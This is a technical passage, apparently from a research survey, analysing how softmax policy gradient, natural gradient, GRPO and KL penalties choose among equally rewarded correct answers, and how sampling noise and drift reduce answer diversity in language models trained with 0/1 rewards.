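But the bound still allows a very uneven policy. With one prompt, three answers and γ = 0, the bound is 2.10, and the probability of the less likely of two correct answers could still fall to 0.4%. At γ = 0.9 the bound exceeds 100. Hu and colleagues call this a weak implicit bias, because it keeps the path near a high-entropy optimum but doesn't identify a limit. They also assume that some optimal policy can get from any state to any other. The two-state process with c = 0.5 violates this assumption,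 because every optimal policy stays in state 1 forever.

### Softmax policy gradient

Ordinary gradient ascent measures its steps in a model's parameters rather than in the probabilities. The simplest case has one prompt and a separate logit θᵢ for each answer. Raising θᵢ by a small amount changes πᵢ at the rate πᵢ(1 − πᵢ) and every other πⱼ at the rate −πᵢπⱼ. Adding up the effects on J gives

dθᵢ/dt = πᵢ(rᵢ − J).

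*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) compares the two methods in this form. Natural gradient moves answer i's logit at the rate rᵢ − J. Softmax policy gradient multiplies that rate by πᵢ, which is small for rare answers. At the start of the three-answer example, softmax policy gradient raises the logits of the two correct answers at rates of 0.1 and 0.06 and lowers the wrong answer's logit at a rate of 0.16.

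Lochab and colleagues point out that the gradient weights each sampled answer only by whether it is correct. Samples of the two correct answers therefore count equally, but the first answer is sampled more often, so its logit rises faster.

Two quantities stay constant along this flow. One is the sum of the logits, because the rates πᵢ(rᵢ − J) add up to J − J = 0. To find the other, let vᵢ = exp(−θᵢ) and let S be the sum of exp(θⱼ) over all answers. Since πᵢ = exp(θᵢ)/S, the product vᵢπᵢ equals 1/S, and

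dvᵢ/dt = −vᵢπᵢ(rᵢ − J) = −(rᵢ − J)/S.

The right-hand side is the same for two answers with equal rewards, so v₁ − v₂ is constant. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, derive this and conclude that the ratio of the likelier tied answer to the other always increases. The ratio is

π₁/π₂ = v₂/v₁ = 1 + (v₂ − v₁)/v₁,

where v₂ − v₁ is a positive constant and v₁ falls for as long as J is below 1.

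They left open whether the ratio v₂/v₁ grows without limit, but it does. They prove that the wrong answer's logit falls to minus infinity. Because the sum of all the logits is constant, the sum of the other two must rise to infinity. The first logit is always the larger of these two, so it rises to infinity and v₁ goes to 0. Then v₂ approaches a positive constant, so the ratio becomes infinite, and the policy converges to (1, 0, 0).

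With more answers, the same argument shows that the correct answer that is most likely at the start ends with all the probability. If several correct answers tie exactly for most likely at the start, they end with equal shares.

Earlier convergence proofs focused on how fast the reward rises. When several actions are optimal, *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* tracks only their total probability. *Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde* (2021) assumes a unique optimal policy to prove its own rate. Its appendix raises the concern that an earlier proof may not handle ties properly, because the optimisation may settle on one optimal action and reduce the probability of another.

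### How quickly the second answer disappears

In the three-answer example, setting the initial logits to θᵢ = log π₀(i) gives v = (2, 10/3, 5). The difference v₂ − v₁ is 4/3, and the product v₁v₂v₃ stays at 100/3 because the sum of the logits is constant. These two equations determine the path.

| Expected reward | First answer | Second answer | Ratio | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 1.7 | 0 |
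| 0.9 | 0.593 | 0.307 | 1.9 | 4 |
| 0.99 | 0.782 | 0.208 | 3.8 | 60 |
| 0.999 | 0.904 | 0.095 | 9.5 | 570 |
| 0.9999 | 0.965 | 0.035 | 28 | 5,300 |
| limit | 1 | 0 | infinite | infinite |

The second correct answer gains a little probability at first, because probability moves from the wrong answer to both correct ones. Later it loses probability to the first. The policy approaches the face faster than it concentrates on a single answer within it. When the wrong answer is down to 0.1%, the second correct answer still has almost 10%. Close to the end, the second answer's probability is roughly proportional to the square root of the wrong answer's.

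Progress along the path is also slow. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that the loss in reward shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by t. Here the loss is about 1/(2t) for large t. Natural gradient reaches 99% at t = 3.2 and 99.9% at t = 5.5.

With more wrong answers, the second correct answer loses its probability sooner. Suppose 20 equally likely wrong answers share the initial 0.2. At 99% success, the two correct answers have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.04, compared with 0.78 and 0.21 when there is one wrong answer. At 99.9% success, the second has a probability of only 0.005. Each of the 20 wrong answers is rare, so its logit falls slowly, and most of the improvement has to come from raising the logits of the correct answers, which is the part of the update that moves their probabilities apart.

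With m equally likely wrong answers, the second correct answer's probability eventually shrinks in proportion to the error rate raised to the power m/(m + 1), which is the square root when m = 1. When m is large, the power is close to 1, so this probability and the error rate shrink at almost the same pace. The large-m case is more relevant to language models because a long answer has an enormous number of wrong alternatives.

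A low initial success rate has a similar effect. Starting from (0.05, 0.03, 0.92), where the correct answers are in the same 5:3 ratio, the policy reaches 99% success at (0.94, 0.05, 0.01). The correct answers' logits must rise much further to reach that point, and the first answer's lead grows throughout. Under natural gradient, the ratio stays at 5:3 in all these cases.

### Normalised advantages and shared parameters

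GRPO divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is √(J(1 − J)) for a 0/1 reward and the exact gradient. All the logits of a prompt then move faster by the same factor, about 10 at 99% success and 32 at 99.9%. The direction doesn't change, so the policy follows the same path towards the same vertex, but faster. For rewards that depend on agreement between samples, Hwang and Hwang prove that dividing the whole update by a positive function of the policy leaves the resting points unchanged, whereas dividing the reward term but not a penalty moves them.

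When one network is trained on several prompts, normalisation does change the path. It gives relatively more weight to prompts where the policy nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails, which changes the direction in which the shared parameters move.

Sharing parameters can also reverse the drift between tied answers. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study a checker that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. The accepted errors tie with the correct answers, as two correct answers do. Let p be the total probability of the accepted answers and q the errors' share of it. Write s_H, s_G and s_N for the gradients of the log-probabilities of accepted errors, correct answers and rejected answers. Under exact gradient flow, the log of the ratio of accepted errors to correct answers changes at the rate

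p(1 − p) [ (s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q |s_H − s_G|² ].

The first term in the brackets can have either sign, while the second is never negative and grows with the errors' share. If there is one answer of each kind and each has its own logit, the first term is −1 and the second is 2q. They sum to 2q − 1, so the likelier accepted answer gains on the other, as before. In a neural network, the first term depends on which parameters the answers share. If the changes that make rejected answers less likely also favour the rarer accepted answer, that answer can catch up. The result gives only the direction of change at the current parameters, so it doesn't determine where training ends.

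In problems with several steps, softmax policy gradient changes the logit of action a in state s at a rate equal to ν(s,a) times the action's advantage. Tied actions may have different advantages before the policy is optimal, so the difference between their values of exp(−θ) is not constant in general.

One experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues contains a tie. They trained a language model to imitate a mixture of three policies, each of which answers questions labelled with years up to a cutoff and refuses later ones. The policies with cutoffs of 2025 and 2026 answer 2025 questions equally well. The 2025 policy supplied 15% of the training transcripts and the 2026 policy supplied 5%, so the 2025 policy had a 75% share of the tied pair. After reinforcement learning on 2025 questions, the model followed the 2025 policy 81% of the time, so that policy's share of the pair was at least 81%.

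The increase is in the direction expected from the softmax gradient, but it is weak evidence. Training used samples rather than the exact gradient, and the model may not have reproduced the 75% share before reinforcement learning began. According to the appendix, the model's choices were also measured with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token and so exaggerates small differences in probability.

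### Does policy gradient find the closest optimum?

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) states a theorem that policy gradient with a 0/1 reward converges to the optimal policy with the smallest KL divergence from the initial policy. In the three-answer example, that policy would be (0.625, 0.375, 0), not (1, 0, 0).

The paper's appendix describes training as two alternating operations. The first conditions the current policy π on being correct, which gives a target q. The second replaces π with the policy that has the smallest D(q, π) among those the model can represent. If the model can represent every policy, one round is enough, because the replacement is q itself. The theorem is true for this procedure, except that a softmax policy can only approach q.

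The appendix shows only that a softmax gradient step has the same direction as a gradient step towards q. The step does not carry out the second operation. At the start of the example, q − π is (0.125, 0.075, −0.2), and multiplying it by J = 0.8 gives the rates at which the logits move, (0.1, 0.06, −0.16). If we held q fixed and kept taking steps, the policy would converge to q. Policy gradient instead recomputes q after every step, and the first step already raises the ratio of the correct answers' probabilities above 5:3.

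The 5:3 ratio changes because softmax gradient takes its small steps in the logits. A small step in the probabilities, such as moving π 1% of the way towards q, would preserve the ratio, as natural gradient does.

The appendix also allows inexact replacements, as long as their errors add up to a finite total. Softmax gradient doesn't meet this condition, because the error at each step is roughly the remaining probability of a wrong answer, which shrinks like 1/t, and the sum of 1/t over all steps is infinite. A finite total also doesn't guarantee that the correct answers end up in the ratio 5:3. If the first replacement lands on (0.69, 0.30, 0.01) and all later ones are exact, the total error is finite, but the ratio stays at 69:30.

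Restricted models cause a further problem, even with exact replacements. Suppose a policy writes two binary digits independently, and every string except 11 is correct. At the start, the first digit is 1 with probability 0.5 and the second is 1 with probability 0.4. The closest optimal policy always writes 0 as the second digit and leaves the first digit's probability of being 1 at 0.5.

Conditioning on a correct answer makes 1 less likely in both positions. The best approximation with independent digits gives 1 a probability of 0.375 in the first position and 0.25 in the second. Another round lowers these to 0.31 and 0.17, and the limit is 1/6 and 0. The procedure reaches an optimal policy, but not the closest one. This contradicts the convergence result in the appendix, because independent digits form an exponential family, the type of model the appendix assumes. Shenfeld and colleagues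 warn, though, that neural networks don't generally satisfy this assumption and may not converge exactly to the closest policy.

Their experiments support the more modest claim that reinforcement learning changes a model less than supervised training on arbitrary correct labels. In one test, a small network classifies handwritten digits, and any digit of the same parity counts as correct, so five labels tie. Supervised training on one arbitrary choice of labels moved the network farther from its starting policy than reinforcement learning did, and worsened its performance on another task more.

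The behaviour of softmax gradient is consistent with this finding. It approaches the vertex nearest to π₀ on the optimal face, but not the nearest point on that face. At 99% success, its policy has a divergence of 0.24, against 0.18 for natural gradient. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained the network on labels drawn from the closest fully correct policy, it also forgot less than after reinforcement learning. This suggests that reinforcement learning hadn't reached the closest policy, although differences between the training methods could also explain the gap.

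### Is collapse inevitable whatever the algorithm?

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* reaches the opposite conclusion, that maximising expected reward always leads to collapse. Its main theorem is correct. Under gradient flow on softmax logits,

d/dt log(πᵢ/πⱼ) = πᵢ(rᵢ − J) − πⱼ(rⱼ − J).

For two correct answers, the right-hand side is (πᵢ − πⱼ)(1 − J), so the more likely one becomes even more likely relative to the other. The conserved difference describes the same drift.

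The paper also says that the result doesn't depend on the optimisation algorithm, exploration or regularisation. Its proof doesn't support this, because the proof uses the ordinary gradient of expected reward alone with respect to the logits. Natural gradient removes the factors πᵢ and πⱼ and leaves rᵢ − rⱼ, which is zero for tied answers, so their ratio doesn't change. With a KL penalty, the objective has a unique optimum, which also keeps tied answers in the ratio they had in π₀.

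According to the abstract, the log-ratio evolves linearly in the difference between rewards. That is true of natural gradient, not of the dynamics in the theorem, and it would mean no collapse between exact ties. The text also concludes that the ratio grows exponentially, but with exact ties the factor 1 − J shrinks as the policy improves. In the three-answer example, the ratio eventually grows only in proportion to the square root of training time.

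When rewards differ, an early lead can be reversed. In a simulation in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, the policy starts at (0.01, 0.05, 0.94) and first moves towards a suboptimal action. After more than 7,000 iterations, it escapes and moves towards the optimal one.

The proposed remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each answer's reward by its current probability and treats the divisor as a constant when taking the gradient. The logits then move at the rate rᵢ − πᵢ Σ rⱼ. In the three-answer example, these are the rates we would get by maximising log π₁ + log π₂, whose maximum defines the analytic centre of the optimal edge. The policy therefore converges to (0.5, 0.5, 0) from any interior start. The method works by replacing expected reward with a strictly concave objective.

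In one of the paper's experiments, an agent moves through a grid to either of two goals with the same reward. There are 35 paths to goal A and 7 to goal B. An entropy bonus that treats all these paths alike would give A 35/42 of the probability, or 83%. GRPO with an entropy bonus went to A almost every time, so the larger number of paths doesn't fully explain the result. The extra concentration on A is consistent with the drift in the theorem, but the agent was trained on samples, and sampling noise can also push a policy towards one goal.

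### Where each method ends

The table compares the limits for the three-answer example. Methods that start from a given policy, or penalise moving away from one, use π₀ = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). All the limits have an expected reward of 1.

| Method | Limiting policy | KL divergence from π₀ |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex method, policy iteration or value iteration | (1, 0, 0) or (0, 1, 0), depending on the order of the answers, the tie-breaking rule or the starting vertex | 0.69 or 1.20 |
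| Interior-point method with crossover | (1, 0, 0) or (0, 1, 0), depending on the implementation | 0.69 or 1.20 |
| Interior-point method without crossover | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.255 |
| Vanishing entropy bonus | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.255 |
| Inverse probability scaling | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.255 |
| Vanishing KL penalty | (0.625, 0.375, 0) | 0.223 |
| Natural policy gradient | (0.625, 0.375, 0) | 0.223 |
| Full projection onto the correct answers | (0.625, 0.375, 0) | 0.223 |
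| Euclidean ascent on the probabilities | (0.6, 0.4, 0) | 0.224 |
| Gradient flow in the log-barrier geometry | (0.651, 0.349, 0) | 0.225 |
| Softmax policy gradient, with or without normalised advantages | (1, 0, 0) | 0.69 |

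## What does sampling noise add to the choice among tied answers?

A language model has too many possible answers to compute the exact gradient, so training estimates it from a batch of answers sampled from the current policy. The estimate equals the exact gradient on average, but each update depends on which answers were sampled. If two correct answers start equally likely, exact softmax gradient updates keep them equally likely, while sampled updates can make either one more likely.

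### The update from a batch

When the model samples answer a and receives reward R, policy gradient adds the following amount to the logit of each answer i:

η (R − B) (1[a = i] − πᵢ)

Here η is the step size, and 1[a = i] equals 1 if the sampled answer is i and 0 otherwise. The baseline B is subtracted from the reward. A baseline chosen before sampling doesn't change the average update, because 1[a = i] − πᵢ averages to zero. With a batch of K samples, we average their updates.

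GRPO uses the batch's own mean reward as the baseline. The differences R − B then add up to zero over the batch, so the πᵢ terms cancel. An answer that appears Nᵢ times has its logit changed by ηNᵢAᵢ/K, where the advantage Aᵢ is its reward minus the batch mean. An answer that doesn't appear keeps its logit. (GRPO also divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the batch's rewards, which we can leave out for now.)

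Suppose we sample eight answers from the policy (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), where the first two answers are correct. If the counts are 5, 1 and 2, each correct sample has an advantage of 0.25, and the log of the ratio of the first answer's probability to the second's rises by η · (5 − 1) · 0.25/8 = 0.125η. If the counts are 2, 4 and 2, it falls by 0.0625η, even though the first answer is more likely.

### From unequal counts to collapse

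Lochab and colleagues describe collapse within the face as a cycle of four steps:

1. The number of times an answer appears in a batch is random, with mean Kπ. Even equally likely answers usually get unequal counts. For example, eight samples from two such answers split four–four only 27% of the time.
2. Every correct sample gets the same push, so likelier answers get larger updates on average.
3. The larger updates widen the gap in probability, which widens the gap in the next batch's expected counts.
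4. An answer that becomes rare is missing from most batches, and loses probability as the sampled correct answers gain it.

The chance that an answer with probability π appears at least once in a batch is 1 − (1 − π)ᴷ.

| Probability of the answer | Batch of 8 | Batch of 32 | Batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 97% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 28% | 72% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 3.2% | 12% |

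For the third step, Lochab and colleagues calculate that the log-ratio changes by ηA⁺K(π₁ − π₂) on average, where A⁺ is the advantage of a correct sample and the update sums over the batch instead of averaging. They conclude that the divergence accelerates as the gap widens. But they treat A⁺ as fixed, although it shrinks as the policy improves.

We can include that effect. Let p and q be the probabilities of two tied answers and J the total probability of a correct answer. If c of the K samples are correct, the two counts differ by c(p − q)/J on average, and each correct sample has an advantage of 1 − c/K. The average of c(1 − c/K) is (K − 1)J(1 − J), so the average change in the log-ratio is

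η (1 − 1/K) (p − q) (1 − J).

Apart from the factor 1 − 1/K, this is the exact gradient's drift, which fades as J approaches 1.

An answer's probability can rise even while it goes unsampled, so the fourth step is also less final than Lochab and colleagues suggest. They write that an answer far below a probability of 1/K can't recover, because its probability can only fall until it is sampled. Suppose the policy is (0.1, 0.05, 0.85), with the wrong answer last, η is 1, and a batch of two contains the first answer and the wrong one. The wrong answer loses so much probability that the unsampled second answer rises from 5% to 5.9%. A rare answer disappears when its probability keeps falling between appearances. If it stayed at 1%, the chance that 100 batches of eight would all miss it is only 0.03%, and when it did appear, it would get as large a push as any other correct sample.

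Lochab and colleagues compare the cycle to a Pólya urn, in which we draw a ball at random and return it with another of the same colour. The urn is also self-reinforcing. But if it starts with one ball of each of two colours, the final share of either colour is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the urn doesn't collapse to a single colour. A softmax policy reinforces more strongly, because adding a constant to an answer's logit multiplies its weight, whereas the urn only adds a ball.

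### Two controlled experiments

Lochab and colleagues tested their account by training a softmax policy with GRPO for 300 steps over 20 possible outputs, three of them correct. They used three starting policies and five random seeds for each.

| Starting shares of the three correct outputs | Runs won by each | Final entropy among correct outputs, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 3, 1, 1 | not stated |
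| 0.41, 0.32, 0.27 | 5, 0, 0 | 32% |
| 0.57, 0.29, 0.14 | 5, 0, 0 | 16% |

From the even start, one output came to dominate in every run, but which one varied between runs. The exact gradient would have kept all three equal, so sampling noise must have determined the winner. From the uneven starts, the initial favourite always won. If each output's chance of winning equalled its starting share, the favourite would win all five runs from the milder start only about 1% of the time. This suggests a systematic drift as well as noise.

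Collapse was incomplete after 300 steps. If only two outputs remained, an entropy of 16% of the maximum would mean a split of about 96 to 4, and 32% would mean about 89 to 11.

*Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (Li, Galhotra and Cardie, 2026) reports a larger simulation with 300 possible responses. Two groups of 20 responses, called modes, were correct and started with equal probability. In 50 runs at each batch size (8, 16 and 32), the probabilities of the modes moved apart, generally further with smaller batches. In the limit of infinitely large batches, they stayed equal.

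Li and colleagues then varied the second mode's size (20, 10 or 5 responses) and added a KL penalty of strength 0.01 or 0.05. In 832 of 900 runs, a mode's expected number of samples per batch fell below one within 1,000 steps. It returned to one within the next 200 updates in only 2.6% of those runs.

All the correct responses started with the same logit, so by symmetry the exact gradient would have kept them equally likely, with or without the penalty. Even the mode with five responses would have kept a fifth of the probability on correct responses, or about 1.5 expected samples in a batch of eight. Sampling noise therefore caused all 832 losses. The penalised objective has its optimum at the original proportions, so these policies had moved away from that optimum. The 200-update window is too short to show whether the penalty would eventually bring them back.

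### How the baseline changes the noise

To isolate the noise, suppose the wrong answers have gone and only two tied answers remain, so p + q = 1. The drift is then zero. With a raw reward of 1 and no baseline, the log-odds log(p/q) change as follows after a single sample:

- If the first answer comes up, which has probability p, they rise by η[1 − (p − q)] = 2ηq.
- If the second comes up, which has probability q, they fall by η[1 + (p − q)] = 2ηp.

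The average change is p · 2ηq − q · 2ηp = 0, and the variance is

p(2ηq)² + q(2ηp)² = 4η²pq(p + q) = 4η²pq.

The policy keeps moving even though both answers are correct and neither is favoured, because a reward of 1 makes whichever answer was sampled more likely. In *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, Lattimore (2026) obtains the same variance in a continuous-time model where rewards fluctuate randomly with standard deviation 1.

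The wandering slows near a vertex. With η = 0.1, the standard deviation of one change is 0.1 at an even split and 0.02 at a 99-to-1 split. A policy that has wandered close to a vertex may therefore stay there for a long time and look as if it has collapsed.

A fixed baseline B multiplies both changes by 1 − B, so the variance becomes 4η²pq(1 − B)². A baseline of 0.5 removes three quarters of the original variance, and a baseline of 1 removes all of it.

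GRPO's baseline, the batch mean, adjusts in this way. If every sample in a batch is correct, the mean is 1 and all the advantages are 0. On the optimal face, GRPO without a KL penalty or an entropy bonus would therefore leave any mixture of correct answers unchanged.

A softmax policy never reaches the face, so some batches still contain a wrong answer. This happens in 7.7% of batches of eight at 99% success, and in 0.8% at 99.9%. In these batches the correct answers usually have unequal counts, so the update changes the ratio between their probabilities. Dividing by the standard deviation makes that change larger. With seven correct samples and one wrong one, the standard deviation is 0.33, so the division triples the update. This is the largest possible factor for batches of eight, whereas the exact gradient's factor has no upper limit.

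Baselines also reduce noise before the policy reaches the face. At (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the standard deviation of one sample's effect on the log-ratio is 0.87η with no baseline and 0.18η with a baseline of 0.8, the expected reward. The drift is 0.04η in both cases. But less noise doesn't always speed up learning. In simulations in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), a baseline equal to the average past reward slowed learning when the best of ten actions started with a probability of 2% or 3%. The policy mostly sampled a suboptimal action, so the baseline was close to that action's reward, and sampling the best action produced only a small update.

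### Step size and batch size

For a single sample at (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) with no baseline, the noise is more than 20 times as large as the drift. Over many samples, the noise partly cancels while the drift adds up, so their relative effect depends on how many samples contribute before the policy changes much.

Let T be the step size times the number of updates, which corresponds to time in the exact gradient flow. If the policy stays close to its starting point, the accumulated drift is 0.04T and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.87√(ηT/K). The table gives both at T = 1.

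| Step size | Batch size | Samples used | Drift | Standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 80 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 8 | 800 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

For small steps, the noise depends on the ratio η/K, so making the batch eight times larger reduces it as much as making the step eight times smaller. Both changes use more samples to reach the same point. They bring training closer to the exact gradient but don't remove the drift that the exact gradient itself causes, so an answer that starts ahead should still gain on the others.

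When the step size η is large, a single sample can almost settle which tied answer the policy picks. Starting from an even split between two tied answers, one single-sample update without a baseline raises the sampled answer's probability to 73% when η = 1 and to 99.3% when η = 5.

Lattimore analyses how noise and drift combine when there are many wrong answers. Suppose all answers start equally likely and two are nearly tied for best. Noise first creates a small difference between the probabilities of these two, and drift then enlarges it while training is still eliminating the wrong answers. Lattimore concludes that policy gradient effectively picks a winner at random unless the step size is very small.

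The formal theorem assumes a small positive gap between the two best actions, but the informal calculation behind it also allows a gap of zero. If s is the total rise in the two leading logits, the variance of their log-odds is about η(eˢ − 1) until the log-odds are around 1 in size, which happens near s = log(1/η). At that point, with η = 0.01 and 100 wrong answers, the policy is right only about 17% of the time, so one of the tied answers can win long before the policy is reliable. Lattimore expects the theorem to fail with only one wrong answer. Simulations partly support this, and it fits the exact gradient's behaviour with few wrong answers.

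### What convergence theorems prove about ties

A single prompt with a fixed set of answers is a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which each action, or arm, has its own average reward. Several theorems show that sampled softmax policy gradient converges to the best arm with probability 1, but they assume there is only one best arm.

Mei, Zhong and colleagues prove convergence for a small constant step size when all the average rewards differ. Their step size is proportional to the square of the smallest gap between rewards, so a tie would make it zero. They note that without the assumption that rewards differ, their argument shows only that the policy approaches a "generalized one-hot policy", which may mix actions with the same reward. They also show that the average update favours the more likely of two tied actions, but they don't extend this argument to random updates.

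*Small steps no more* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2025) extends the convergence result to any constant step size, again assuming no ties. Mei, Dai and colleagues believe the algorithm works without this assumption, but call removing it an open question. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) makes the same assumption and states a similar belief about its own results.

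*Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jia and Ouyang, 2026) allows ties between suboptimal arms if the step size is small, but requires a unique best arm. *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) bounds the total loss of reward for step sizes that must shrink to zero as the smallest gap does, so it doesn't cover exact ties either.

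With only two answers, both correct, and no baseline, the policy does not converge to a single answer. The log-odds change by zero on average and by at most 2η in any step. By a standard theorem, such a process either settles at a finite value or swings between arbitrarily high and arbitrarily low values forever. It can't settle, because at any finite value both answers keep being sampled, and each sample moves the log-odds by an amount that doesn't shrink to zero. So each answer in turn gets arbitrarily close to certainty and later loses its lead, while the expected reward stays at 1.

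When there are also wrong answers, the drift favours the most probable of the tied answers but weakens as the policy improves. None of these theorems establishes whether the drift eventually outweighs the random movement caused by sampling noise.

With GRPO's baseline, the noise weakens along with the drift, because a batch moves the policy only if it contains a wrong answer. The drift adds up in one direction while the noise partly cancels, which suggests that the policy eventually settles on one answer. This argument isn't a proof, and Jia and Ouyang's discrete-time theorem doesn't cover GRPO, because it allows only baselines that don't depend on the current sample, and GRPO's batch mean does.

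Exact natural gradient keeps tied answers in their original ratio, but the sampled version can end at a vertex. Without a baseline, the sampled version adds ηR/π(a) to the logit of the sampled answer a, so rare answers get very large updates when they are sampled. *Small steps no more* cites a proof that this method can, with positive probability, sample the same answer forever.

We can check this for two correct answers. Each time the first answer comes up, its log-odds rise by at least η. After n repeats in a row, the second answer's probability is at most a constant times e^(−ηn). The sum of these probabilities over n is finite, so there is a positive chance that the second answer never appears again, in which case the policy converges to the first.

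## Do language models trained on correct-or-incorrect rewards keep several correct answers?

In most experiments, language models keep fewer correct answers than they started with. After training with a 0/1 reward, small models usually repeat the same correct answer more often, even when they become more accurate. A KL penalty or a different objective can preserve some of the variety, though this sometimes lowers accuracy.

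### Diversity among correct answers

The most direct measurements come from d'Aliberti and colleagues, whose benchmark includes the colouring prompt. Let q_c be the share of solution c among a model's correct answers to a prompt. Their measure, pairwise correct-mode diversity, is the chance that two correct answers are different solutions:

1 − Σ q_c², summed over all solutions.

For the policy (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), whose first two answers are correct, the shares are 0.625 and 0.375 and the diversity is 0.47. The diversity would be 0.5 for an even split between two solutions, 0.75 for an even split among four, and 0 for a model that always gives the same one. Wrong answers don't affect it. We estimate it by sampling many answers to a prompt, discarding the wrong ones and computing the fraction of the remaining pairs that differ.

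The benchmark has five tasks, and in each the checker also identifies which solution an answer contains.

| Task | What counts as a different solution | Known solutions per prompt, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Colour a graph | A different colouring | 6 |
| Reach a target number by arithmetic | A different calculation, ignoring the order of terms | 5 |
| Write a Python function that returns a divisor of each of four numbers | A different list of divisors | 229 |
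| Solve an equation by choosing operations | A different series of intermediate equations | 5 |
| Plan a snack within nutrition limits | A different set of ingredients | 18 |

d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, Falcon3-1B and Qwen2.5-3B, which have roughly 0.5, 1 and 3 billion parameters. Each run covered one task, with 384 training prompts, eight visits to each prompt and 16 sampled answers per visit. They then tested the model on 128 other prompts. Their main baseline was Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide the advantages by their standard deviation.

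Across five tasks and three training methods, the diversity of Qwen2.5-3B's answers fell in 14 of 15 comparisons. Averaged over the tasks where diversity was measurable before and after training, it fell by 51–65% for the two larger models and by about 99% for the smallest. On the snack task, Qwen2.5-0.5B started with a diversity of 0.91, equivalent to 11 equally likely sets of ingredients, and ended at 0.

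The diversity measure needs at least two correct answers to a prompt, so the average could also fall because training changed which prompts it includes. To control for this, d'Aliberti and colleagues drew 64 new answers per prompt on the colouring and snack tasks and compared only prompts with at least two correct answers both before and after training. Diversity still fell in all 30 runs, so the policies came to favour some correct answers over others. Both the softmax gradient and sampling noise can cause this before a policy is fully accurate.

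The Python task shows a different kind of collapse, in which a model can lose its variety without reaching the optimal face. At the start, eight answers from Qwen2.5-0.5B to one prompt were almost always eight different strings, but by the end of all five Dr. GRPO runs they were identical. One run with these settings ended with a pass@8 of 100%. Another ended at 17%, so its model was repeating a wrong answer on about five prompts in six.

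Training had little chance of correcting this because only 1.5% of the batches in the Python runs contained both correct and wrong answers. With the batch mean as the baseline, the other batches gave no reward gradient.

Large commercial models also show little variety. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 128 harder colouring prompts eight times each and was right all 1,024 times, but its eight answers to each prompt contained an average of only 1.16 different colourings. All seven commercial models in the study had fewer than 1.5 effective solutions, the number of equally likely solutions that would give the same diversity. These measurements are of finished models, so they don't show how much of the concentration came from reinforcement learning.

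### What a KL penalty preserves

d'Aliberti and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with a KL penalty towards the initial model, using strengths β of 0.001, 0.01, 0.04, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The results depended on the task. On the snack task, β = 0.3 kept diversity at 0.93, close to the initial 0.91, with a pass@8 of 83%. Without a penalty, two runs averaged 53%.

A model can reach that pass@8 without usually being right on its first try. If every prompt had the same success rate, 20% per answer would be enough for a pass@8 of 83%. A model that always gives the same answer to a prompt gains nothing from seven more tries.

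On the equation task, the same penalty gave a diversity of only 0.10 and a pass@8 of 21%, compared with 46% in two runs without a penalty. A low success rate before training could explain the lower pass@8. At β = 0.3, the exact optimum multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/0.3), or about 28. A model that is right 1% of the time would improve to 22%, but one that is right 0.1% of the time would reach less than 3%.

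The sweep also differs from the exact optimum in that diversity rose with β. When correct answers tie, the penalised optimum keeps their initial proportions at every β > 0, so a weak penalty should preserve diversity among them as well as a strong one. The rise suggests that a weak penalty couldn't counter the drift and noise of training, so the models moved away from their optimum, as happened in the simulations by Li and colleagues and in the experiment where a model had to write 1 or 2.

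*PrAg-PO* (2026), a paper on training models for mathematics, reports that raising β to 0.04 delayed a breakdown in training but substantially lowered accuracy. The penalty likely slowed the model's progress or limited its exploration, which is how *PrAg-PO* interprets the result. The location of the one-prompt optimum doesn't explain the lower accuracy, because at β = 0.04 that optimum still multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e²⁵, or about 70 billion.

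### A planning model that keeps losing paths after it stops making mistakes

The clearest example of collapse within the face comes from a much smaller model. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer to find paths through a network of 100 points. Each prompt named a start and a destination, and any valid path earned a reward of 1. They first trained the model to imitate random paths, ten for each start-destination pair in the training set, and then trained it by policy gradient on paths it generated itself.

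To measure diversity, they sampled 100 paths for each pair and counted the different correct ones. Without a KL penalty, accuracy on the training pairs rose to 100% and stayed there, while the number of different paths kept falling until the model produced only one per pair. Once accuracy reached 100%, no wrong answers were left to remove, so any further loss of diversity was among paths with equal rewards.

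Sampling noise can explain the loss of diversity. Wang and colleagues used the raw reward with no baseline, so every sampled path became more likely. They prove that, once only valid choices have positive probability, the expected divergence of an even split from the policy never falls. For two tied choices with probabilities p and 1 − p, the divergence is log cosh(ℓ/2), where ℓ = log(p/(1 − p)) is the log-odds. This function is convex in ℓ, so random updates that change ℓ by zero on average raise the expected divergence.

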